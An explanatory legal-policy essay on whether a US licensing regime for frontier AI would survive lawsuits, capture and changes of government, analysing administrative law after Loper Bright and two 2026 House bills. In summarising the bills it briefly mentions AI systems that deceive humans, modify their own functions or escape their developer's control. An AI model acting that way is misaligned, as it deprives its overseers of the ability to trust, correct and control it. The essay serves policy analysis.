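# Would a licensing regime for frontier AI last? Agency discretion, judicial deference and informal pressure in the United States

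## What licensing is and how courts review agencies

A licensing regime is a law that forbids an activity until a government agency permits it. The United States licenses nuclear reactors, vaccines and many exports this way. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI executives have proposed licensing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A developer would need permission before training such a model, or before releasing it. Permission to release a model is called pre-deployment approval.

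At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for a new agency to license advanced AI systems. Senator Lindsey Graham also supported "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023). Congress has not created one. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, notes that the order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. In the same year, though, the Commerce Department applied existing export control law to one developer, Anthropic.

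Even if a licensing statute for AI did some good at first, whether it still worked ten years later would depend largely on administrative law, the rules on what agencies may do and who can stop them.

### Five ways to regulate

People use "licensing" loosely. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from disclosure, registration and auditing. Liability, the ordinary duty to pay for harm, is a fifth form of regulation. Several examples below come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a consumer guide to what it does and does not approve.

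| Form | What the law demands | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Get the agency's permission first | A company shows the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it |
| Registration | Tell the agency who you are and what you do | A foreign food factory registers with the FDA before exporting to the United States |
| Disclosure | Tell the public | A manufacturer prints nutrition facts on the packet, and the FDA does not approve the label beforehand |
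| Audit | Let an independent examiner check you against a standard | An outside accounting firm examines a listed company's annual accounts |
| Liability | Pay for the harm you cause | A shop compensates a customer who slipped on its wet floor |

Licensing is distinctive because an agency can block a company by doing nothing. Until the agency decides on a licence application, it has in practice refused it, whereas a company can usually carry on while its registration form is waiting to be processed. So a licensing agency has power over companies even before it decides anything, and delay hurts the applicant more than the official.

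The name of a requirement is not a reliable guide to how it works. The FDA warns that registering a facility "does not denote approval", but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits, which Guha and colleagues count as licensing under another name. They add that a disclosure duty can be so expensive that only a few companies can meet it, and then it works like a licence or a ban. The rules for infant formula fall between registration and licensing. A manufacturer must send the FDA a submission at least 90 days before marketing a new formula. The agency does not approve the formula, but it reviews the submission and can object. If an AI law followed that model, its sponsors could truthfully say that it did not create a licence, but companies would still wait for the agency.

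The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" broadly, to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission", so renaming a permission does not take it outside the Act.

### From Congress to an agency to a court

An agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, quotes that phrase from the Supreme Court. A licensing regime would therefore begin with a statute. Suppose that Congress created an AI commission and required a licence from it before anyone could release a model that poses "a severe risk to public safety".

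The commission would then act through rules and orders. A rule applies generally and to the future, and could set which models need a licence and which tests a developer must run. An order settles a particular case, and the APA counts granting, refusing, revoking or conditioning a licence as an order. To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone interested, considers them, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The final rule may not differ so much from the proposal that affected companies had no fair chance to comment on it. An agency may skip these steps for good cause, for instance when they would be impracticable.

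To sue, a company that dislikes the result must have standing and must challenge a final agency action. Standing requires a concrete injury that the agency caused and that a court could put right. The Congressional Research Service explains that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and its decision determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. Refusing a licence plainly qualifies, but issuing a press release or taking a negotiating position may not. A developer that holds back a model because an official asked it to may therefore have no final action to challenge.

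Congress can also pass a statute that bars courts from reviewing an agency's decision, though judges require clear and convincing evidence that it meant to. Courts decline to review a decision when the statute gives them no standard to judge it by. The usual example is an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone. A developer could therefore sue over a refused licence, but a citizen who feared an unlicensed model could rarely force the commission to act against it unless Congress had written enforcement guidelines into the statute.

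How long a licensing rule stays open to challenge depends on the time limit for suing, which is six years by default. Until 2024 many courts counted from the date of the agency's action, but in *Corner Post* the Supreme Court ruled that the six years start when the action injures the person suing. An AI company founded in 2036 could therefore challenge a licensing rule made in 2027, unless Congress had set a deadline that ran from the date of the rule.

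If the company wins, the APA directs the court to "set aside" the unlawful action. On the traditional view, the action then loses legal effect for everyone, a remedy called vacatur. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the APA allows this. In June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Court limited a related remedy, the nationwide injunction, to what the parties to the case need for complete relief. If the traditional view survives, one developer's victory would void a licensing rule for the whole industry; otherwise, the rule might still bind every company that had not sued.

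Courts have a weaker remedy for delay. A court can compel an agency to take an action required by law, but cannot tell it how to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)*. The APA also does not provide for money damages. An order requiring the commission to decide is of little use to a developer whose model may be out of date within months.

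### What exactly did the agency decide?

Suppose the commission refuses a licence because, in its tests, the model helped novices plan how to make a pathogen. The refusal involves four decisions, about the law, the facts, the policy and the procedure, and courts review each one differently.

The commission might interpret "severe risk" in the statute to include dangers that arise only after a user removes the model's safeguards. Judges decide for themselves what the statute means. They give the agency's interpretation more or less weight depending on how persuasive its reasoning is, unless Congress has delegated the choice to the agency.

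It has also found that the model gave real help and that the novices could not have got as far without it. Judges are far more deferential to these findings of fact. After a formal hearing, they overturn a finding only if it lacks substantial evidence. In less formal proceedings, they ask whether the finding was arbitrary. The Congressional Research Service says courts are sometimes especially deferential towards scientific or technical predictions. That would help an AI regulator, since much of its case for refusing a licence would consist of predictions.

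The court would also review the commission's decision to refuse outright when it could have allowed a limited release to vetted users. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge may not replace that choice with a better one, but requires a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. The commission would lose if it had ignored an important part of the problem or relied on considerations that Congress did not intend. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. Poor handling of public comments can also be enough for an agency to lose. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer one comment properly.

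An agency may also change its policy. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, it must give a reasoned explanation for the change, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. A commission could therefore tighten its tests as models improved, and a later one could loosen them, as long as each gave such an explanation.

Finally, courts check whether the commission followed proper procedure by publishing its testing rule in draft, taking comments and following its own regulations. Courts enforce the steps the law requires but may not add others. For that reason, the Supreme Court struck down an extra round of public comment that lower courts had imposed on agencies in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015).

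Agencies are therefore more vulnerable in court on questions of law than on questions of fact or policy, a conclusion the lawyers Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin also reach in *After Chevron*. Much of the argument in a real case would be over which kind of question the court was facing. For example, a developer would argue that calling a model's risk "severe" is a reading of the statute, while the commission would argue that it is a judgement about evidence.

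### Chevron's two steps

For forty years, courts deferred more to agencies on questions of law because of a 1984 case about factory permits. Under the Clean Air Act, companies in some areas needed a permit before building or modifying a large "stationary source" of pollution. Congress had not made clear whether a source was each boiler and smokestack or the whole plant. The EPA under President Reagan chose the whole plant, as if a bubble enclosed it. A company could then replace a piece of equipment without a permit, so long as the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged that reading, and the oil company Chevron defended it.

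The Supreme Court sided with the EPA. Only six justices took part, according to Ballotpedia's *Chevron deference (doctrine)*, and they were unanimous. Their opinion gave judges a procedure in two steps:

1. Ask whether Congress has directly addressed the precise question. If it has, its answer binds both the agency and the court.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, ask whether the agency's reading is a reasonable one. If so, accept it, even if the court would have read the words differently.

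The justices found no clear answer on "stationary source" at step one and found the bubble reasonable at step two. They reasoned that judges are not experts in the field and belong to neither political branch, whereas an agency has expertise and answers to the President. Bamberger and colleagues point out that the rule changed the outcome only in the fairly narrow set of cases where a judge disagreed with the agency's reading but had to admit that it was reasonable.

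Within that class, *Chevron* helped rules survive in court, but it could also help a later government reverse them, because a court might have to accept opposite readings of the same words. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* (2024) that the federal communications regulator relied on *Chevron* both to impose net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and later to remove it.

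The Supreme Court ended the rule by six votes to three on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over who pays for observers on fishing boats. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves.

### What it means for a regime to last

A licensing regime is durable if it survives a lawsuit, capture by interested parties and a change of government.

To survive a lawsuit, the regime has to keep working after a developer has asked a court to strike down the statute, a rule or a refusal to grant a licence. It could survive losing an occasional case, but not losing the power to require licences at all.

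Capture means that the regulator comes to serve some or all of the companies it regulates at the public's expense. It can happen without a judge's involvement, and the regime may still appear to work well from outside. Several companies have supported AI licensing, and Guha and colleagues suspect that part of the appeal may be protection from growing competition.

A change of government gives the same powers to people who may want to end the regime. They can ask Congress to repeal it, but repeal is hard to pass. They can rewrite its rules, which takes time and requires them to give reasons. Or they can stop enforcing it, which they can usually do quickly and without giving reasons.

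It makes sense to apply the tests in that order. A regime that is struck down in its first major case will not last long enough to be worth capturing, and a new government takes over whatever the courts and the industry have left in place. The lawsuit test is also the most technical of the three, because it depends on the wording of the statute, especially what it requires developers to do and whom it puts in charge.

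## Identify what the scheme asks and who decides

A bill on frontier AI can run to more than seventy pages, but the answers to seven questions usually show how it would work:

1. What triggers it? Usually the trigger is the computing power used in training, the size of the company or a danger that the model poses.
2. Which act needs permission? It could be training a model, releasing it or using it inside the company.
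3. Who decides? It may be a cabinet secretary, an independent board or a private auditor.
4. By what standard? The word "safe" leaves an agency much more room than a list of tests to pass.
5. By when must the decision come?
6. What happens if the agency is silent? Silence may count as consent, as it does for infant formula, or as refusal, as it does for new drugs.
7. What review does the company get? It matters how soon a judge can look at the decision, and whether the decision stays in force until then.

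A licence differs from other forms of regulation mainly in what happens when the agency does not respond. Under a licensing regime, the developer may not go ahead until the agency approves. If the developer may go ahead without a response, the agency has at most a power to object.

### From a Senate hearing to rival bills

Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023 started a series of proposals. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggested safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences as one way to enforce them. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for licensing by an independent body, although it described a duty to register with that body. In the previous Congress, S. 5616, a Senate bill on GovInfo, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models,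 advanced chips and rented computing power. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have made developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department would also have had 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the bill text on congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among the options to study. Whether this compulsory testing amounts to a licence depends on whether developers may release a model before the department has finished.

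### Two House bills compared

Two House bills from 2026 show how widely current proposals differ. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) in September. The table lists the FRONTIER Act's registration duty and emergency orders separately because they work in opposite ways.

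| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: charter and approval | FRONTIER Act: registration | FRONTIER Act: emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations; the Secretary could move the line | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, by a company above set levels of revenue and AI spending | A model above 10²⁶ operations that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
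| Act that needs permission | Building or selling advanced AI, and releasing it to the public | None, but the company must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a model | None in advance; an order can stop development, release or internal use |
| Who decides | The Secretary of a new Department of AI | Nobody; an Under Secretary of Commerce receives the statement | The Secretary of Commerce |
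| Standard | Rules that the department would write | A true and current statement, and a paid fee | A present or impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline | None in the sponsors' summary | A year after enactment, or 90 days after the company qualifies, if later | A provisional order lapses within 45 days, a final one after 90 unless renewed |
| Agency silence | No rule in the sponsors' summary | The company carries on | The company carries on, and any existing order lapses |
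| Review | No special route in the sponsors' summary | The government has to sue to collect a penalty | A hearing first, then a federal court in Washington once the order is final |

### A ban, a pause and a licence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions.

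The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, initially defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who left the department's posts empty, or a Congress that withheld the department's funding, would prolong the pause without a vote to extend it.

Licensing would begin when the pause ended. Stan reports that any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, so the department could stop a model at either point. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would have to give the Secretary complete access to their digital and physical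 infrastructure, including data centres. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

The sponsors have explained less about how the department would handle an application. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September, Sanders and Casar promise "clear rules and model review processes" but mention no deadline for a decision, no default outcome if the department is late and no special route to court. The APA's general rules would fill any such gaps. Those rules favour the department because a court could order it to decide on an application but not to approve it.

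Sanders argues that letting AI companies make the technology more powerful would be irresponsible because their leaders admit they are losing control of it. Casar argues that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees also endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

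Opponents point to the benefits that a halt would put at risk. In a statement from ITIF (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He expects more capable systems to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Castro was responding to the bill's announcement, about three weeks before the sponsors released its text. The bill would let most development resume under a charter. The strength of his objection depends on how long the pause lasts, which the bill ties to staffing and rule-writing, and these can take years.

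Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would require the department to work with the State Department towards such agreements, but the pause would not depend on one. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, told Roll Call that it preferred "a more measured approach".

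As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law. In September, Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both houses in the November elections, and Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

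### Registration, auditors and an emergency brake

The FRONTIER Act instead lets a developer release a model by default unless the government steps in. The bill grew out of one part of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the initial threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

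A developer's duties would grow with its size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model no later than its release, and report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would need a government-licensed auditor as well.

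Under the registration clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer can proceed once it has filed the statement and paid a fee, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject the statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that spends billions on AI.

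The bill provides licences only for auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. An auditor would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, and would report at least every six months. The developer would then have to describe within 14 days what it was doing about any recommendations, and the auditor would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. The bill does not expressly require the developer to adopt the recommendations. However, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a strict Under Secretary might use them to give the auditors more power.

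Inaction by the Under Secretary could have the opposite effect. The duty to hire an auditor starts no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an auditor that can take on a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed any, companies would never have to hire one. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, delay keeps companies waiting.

The emergency power is the part of the bill that could stop a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be involved in one of the listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological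 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1. The order would need only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. The developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The order would lapse by April 15, so to keep the model suspended, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

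Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order is not a final agency action, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until a final order followed. A judge could not examine the evidence behind the provisional order before then, and might never do so if the Secretary let the order lapse. After a final order, the federal district court in Washington would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review and would have to set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Six weeks is a long time to keep a model off the market without a judge reviewing the evidence, but a licensing requirement would make every covered model wait, including those under no suspicion.

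The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on that ground, and a developer could sue over an action taken outside the procedure. It might therefore reach some informal requests that the APA does not. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign policy, could argue that the clause did not apply.

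Supporters present the bill as a way to protect the public without slowing the industry. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praises it for covering only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and sparing start-ups. The sponsors also want a single national standard, and the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. Anyone who shares Casar's view will reply that an emergency brake comes too late. If a model's dangers were serious but not yet imminent, the company would still decide whether to release it.

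LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 and had taken no further action as of early September. It too will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Access, vetoes and waiting periods

Other proposals fall between these two bills. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board with 45-day pre-release access to models. Such access becomes licensing if the company must also wait for the board's consent before releasing the model. Otherwise the company still decides whether to release it. A separate Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. If developers could release models until the government used that power, it would be a veto like the FRONTIER Act's emergency order. The bar could be lower, since a model can be unsafe without threatening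 an imminent catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Testing and resident evaluators are forms of access. The power to block training would be a licence if each large training run needed clearance beforehand, and a veto if runs could proceed unless the government stepped in. The waiting period is neither, because it would end on a set date whether or not an official had acted. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

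### How much each leaves to the agency

The Sanders–Casar bill leaves the most to the agency. The Secretary would decide which systems count as advanced, write the rules for approving them and apply them to each company. Even the outright ban would require considerable judgement. In their early summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as matching or exceeding human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the bill itself refers to exceeding human performance in most domains or tasks. Under either definition, someone has to choose which tasks to test and which humans to compare against, and these choices could make an existing product illegal.

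The Senate draft and Amodei's outline both rely on a broad word, "unsafe" in the draft and "risky" in the outline. The agency's power would depend on how broadly Congress defined that word.

The FRONTIER Act leaves less to agency discretion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rule-making authority as "narrow". That is fair for registration and public reports, since Congress would set most of their contents. It is less accurate for safety frameworks and auditors, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every framework and decide which auditors had shown enough independence from the industry and had an adequate plan. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to judge when a risk was imminent. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing such a risk, a final order would have to include a technical assessment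 that applied them; otherwise, the order could omit the assessment.

The two bills also differ on who can change the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the 10²⁶ figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the Secretary could lower the threshold at once, but the same authority might let a later Secretary raise it until the law covered almost no models.

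## Test the statute without Chevron deference

If either House bill became law, developers would soon argue in court about what counts as training a model, releasing one, or an imminent risk. Since *Chevron* deference ended in June 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute's wording. How much this weakens a licensing regime depends largely on which decisions Congress expressly gives to the agency.

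### The herring case

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from the Atlantic herring fishery. Federal fisheries law lets the government require fishing vessels to carry observers, who collect data for conservation. The law makes three groups cover the cost: foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programmes and vessels in the North Pacific. For the two domestic groups, it caps the fee at 2% or 3% of the value of the catch. It has no similar provision for Atlantic herring vessels.

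The National Marine Fisheries Service once paid for the herring observers itself. In 2020 it issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half of the trips by certain boats, and required owners to hire one when the government did not provide one. The agency estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day and could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20%. Several fishing companies sued.

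The federal appeals court in Washington found the law unclear on this point and deferred to the agency under *Chevron*. One judge dissented, concluding that the agency had no power to charge herring boats because Congress had made other boats pay and had not mentioned herring boats. A second appeals court also sided with the agency. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*. It overruled *Chevron*, so courts rather than agencies now decide what an unclear law means. It then sent both cases back without deciding whether this law let the agency charge herring boats.

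### Roberts and Kagan on who should fill the gaps

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the APA. Section 706 requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". It sets deferential tests for an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, but none for its legal interpretations. Roberts inferred that Congress wanted judges to answer legal questions themselves, as he believed they had done before 1946.

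*Chevron* rested on a presumption that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it wants the agency to choose between the possible meanings. Roberts called this a fiction, because Congress often creates an ambiguity by accident or because it never considered the question. Judges also resolve ambiguities in cases that involve no agency. In his view, every statute has a best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and for any interpretation, "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

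Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor and, in one of the two cases, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. Kagan argued that Congress knows its statutes will have gaps and would usually prefer an expert agency to fill them. One of her examples was a law that requires the government to restore "natural quiet" to the Grand Canyon. Legal training does not help a judge decide how many sightseeing flights a day that allows. She also argued that Section 706 requires courts to decide legal questions but does not forbid deference to agencies, since a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a legal question. She added that Congress had not abolished *Chevron* in forty years, and she knew of only two statutes that opted out of it.

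Kagan listed AI among the fields in which courts would now "play a commanding role". An AI licensing law would contain many vague phrases like "natural quiet", and someone would have to decide how much help with a weapon makes a risk "severe", or how many safeguards are "adequate".

The two justices agreed that Congress may give such choices to an agency, but disagreed about what courts should assume when Congress has not said who decides. Their disagreement matters a great deal for old statutes, which Congress wrote while *Chevron* was in force or before anyone had thought of AI. The sponsors of a new law can avoid much of the problem by naming the decision-maker.

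*Loper Bright* could also make a licensing regime more stable. Roberts complained that *Chevron* let agencies change their interpretations as often as they liked. Now, once a court has settled on the best reading, a new commission cannot replace it. But if the first court reads the law narrowly, a government that favours licensing will probably need Congress to amend it.

Past court decisions give older regulatory programmes some protection that an AI licensing law would lack. Roberts wrote that earlier decisions upholding agency actions under *Chevron* remain valid, although lower courts disagree about how much of each decision this preserves.

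### Where agencies still have discretion

Roberts accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice. The clearest case is an express delegation, in which Congress tells the agency to define a term. One of his examples is a law that requires companies to report any defect at a nuclear facility that might lead to a "substantial safety hazard". The law leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. An AI statute could similarly refer to "a severe risk, as defined by the Commission".

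Congress can also tell an agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or it can use an open term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the EPA regulates certain power plant emissions if it finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary". One panellist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that a general power to make rules does not trigger deference unless it also gives the agency some discretion.

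Even then, a judge decides how far that discretion extends. If Congress let an AI commission define "severe risk" in a law about mass casualties, a court would probably not let the commission include copyright infringement. Within those limits, the court would ask only whether the commission reached its decision by sound reasoning.

Even if a statute gives an agency no discretion, the agency can still ask a court for Skidmore respect, named after a 1944 Supreme Court case. The judge gives the agency's interpretation as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency deserve, but does not have to follow it. The agency's expertise also counts when the interpretation rests on technical facts. Chief Justice Roberts added in Loper Bright that an interpretation is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. An AI commission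 would therefore have good reason to publish its main interpretations in its first year or so. A later commission that reversed them would have a weaker claim to respect.

Courts disagree about how strong this respect should be. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that an immigration board was "entitled to" *Skidmore* deference on which thefts can lead to deportation. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* reports that two law professors argued the panel had used *Skidmore* to replace *Chevron* without working out the statute's best reading for itself. The full court later declined to rehear the case. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), most other courts have not followed the panel's approach. The foundation, which opposed *Chevron*,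 thinks an agency's view should matter only as evidence of what the words originally meant. If the Supreme Court agrees, an AI commission's technical expertise will count for little when judges interpret the statute.

Agency expertise counts for much more on questions of fact and policy, where *Loper Bright* left the APA's deferential tests in place. The leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which applied the test to deregulation. The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled against it because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

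A more recent case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), shows how deferential this review can be. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, mainly to carry crude oil. An appeals court faulted the board's environmental study for covering too little of the extra drilling and refining that the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such a study. The same opinion confirmed that judges review an agency's reading of a statute "de novo", or from scratch, as *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) points out.

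By analogy, an AI commission could expect considerable freedom to choose which dangers to test for and how long to test. The comparison is imperfect because the law in *Seven County* required the board only to study the railway's environmental effects, not to prevent them. Judges may scrutinize an agency more closely when it uses its study to keep a product off the market.

The hardest question to classify, and perhaps the most common, is whether a particular model poses a "severe risk". The answer depends both on what the words mean and on what the model can do. In the 1940s, the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on such mixed questions, such as whether boys who sold newspapers were "employees" under labour law. Roberts treated those cases as limited and inconsistent exceptions. Kagan replied that agencies and courts often work out what a statutory term means by applying it case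 by case. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation concedes that it is still unclear how much deference, if any, an agency should get on mixed questions. Congress could strengthen the commission's position by requiring a licence for any model that "in the judgment of the Commission" poses a severe risk. Roberts cited a water pollution law with similar wording as an example of delegated discretion.

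### One definition, written three ways

Suppose Congress requires anyone releasing a "frontier model" to first get a licence from a new commission. A developer trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Its training methods are efficient, so it performs as well as older models that took 2 × 10²⁶. The commission's tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Whether the developer needs a licence depends on how Congress defined "frontier model".

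| Draft | Wording | Who decides about this model |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | "No person may release a frontier model without a licence." The commission may make rules to carry out the Act. | A court |
| Fixed threshold | A frontier model is a general-purpose model "trained with more than 10²⁶ operations". | Congress, which has already exempted it |
| Adjustable threshold | The threshold is 10²⁶ operations "or another figure that the Commission sets by rule". To change it, the commission must find that models above the new figure pose a risk of mass casualties, after considering training efficiency, test results and the cost to developers. | The commission, within limits that a court enforces |

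If the statute did not define "frontier model", the commission might issue a rule defining it as any model as capable as one it has already licensed. Under *Chevron*, a court could have upheld that rule as reasonable. A court would now ask what "frontier model" best meant when Congress passed the law, using dictionaries, technical usage and the rest of the statute. The commission would argue that "frontier" is a relative term, so its meaning can stay fixed while the models it covers change. The developer might answer that Congress had in mind the largest training runs of the time. The judge would probably accept the commission's findings about what the model can do, but those findings would not settle whether "frontier" refers to capability or to the size of the training run. Either side could win, and a loss for the commission could exempt every efficient model until Congress amended the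 law.

With a fixed threshold, a developer whose model falls below it needs no licence, however dangerous the model is. A court would do little more than compare two numbers. The commission could lose control of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, but neither a judge nor a later commission could raise the threshold.

Even a fixed number does not prevent every legal dispute. Suppose the developer used another 3 × 10²⁵ operations to refine the model after its initial training, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The court would defer to the commission on how many operations the developer used, which is a question of fact, but whether refining a model counts as "training" it is a question of law. Congress could avoid that dispute by specifying which operations to count, or by letting the commission decide.

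If the threshold were adjustable, the commission could propose lowering it to 5 × 10²⁵. If the developer sued over the final rule, the court would first check that the statute allows such a change, which it plainly does. The court would then interpret the statute's conditions. The developer might argue that a model does not "pose a risk of mass casualties" if its user would still need a well-equipped laboratory. If the commission won that argument, the court would ask whether it had considered all the required factors, answered important comments and explained why the evidence supported the new figure. The commission would not have to prove that 5 × 10²⁵ was the best figure.

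The main weakness of the adjustable threshold is delay. The developer could release its model while the commission was still collecting comments on the proposed rule. A later commission could also raise the threshold and exempt most models, as long as it met the same conditions. If Congress set no conditions, opponents could object that it had delegated too much power to the commission.

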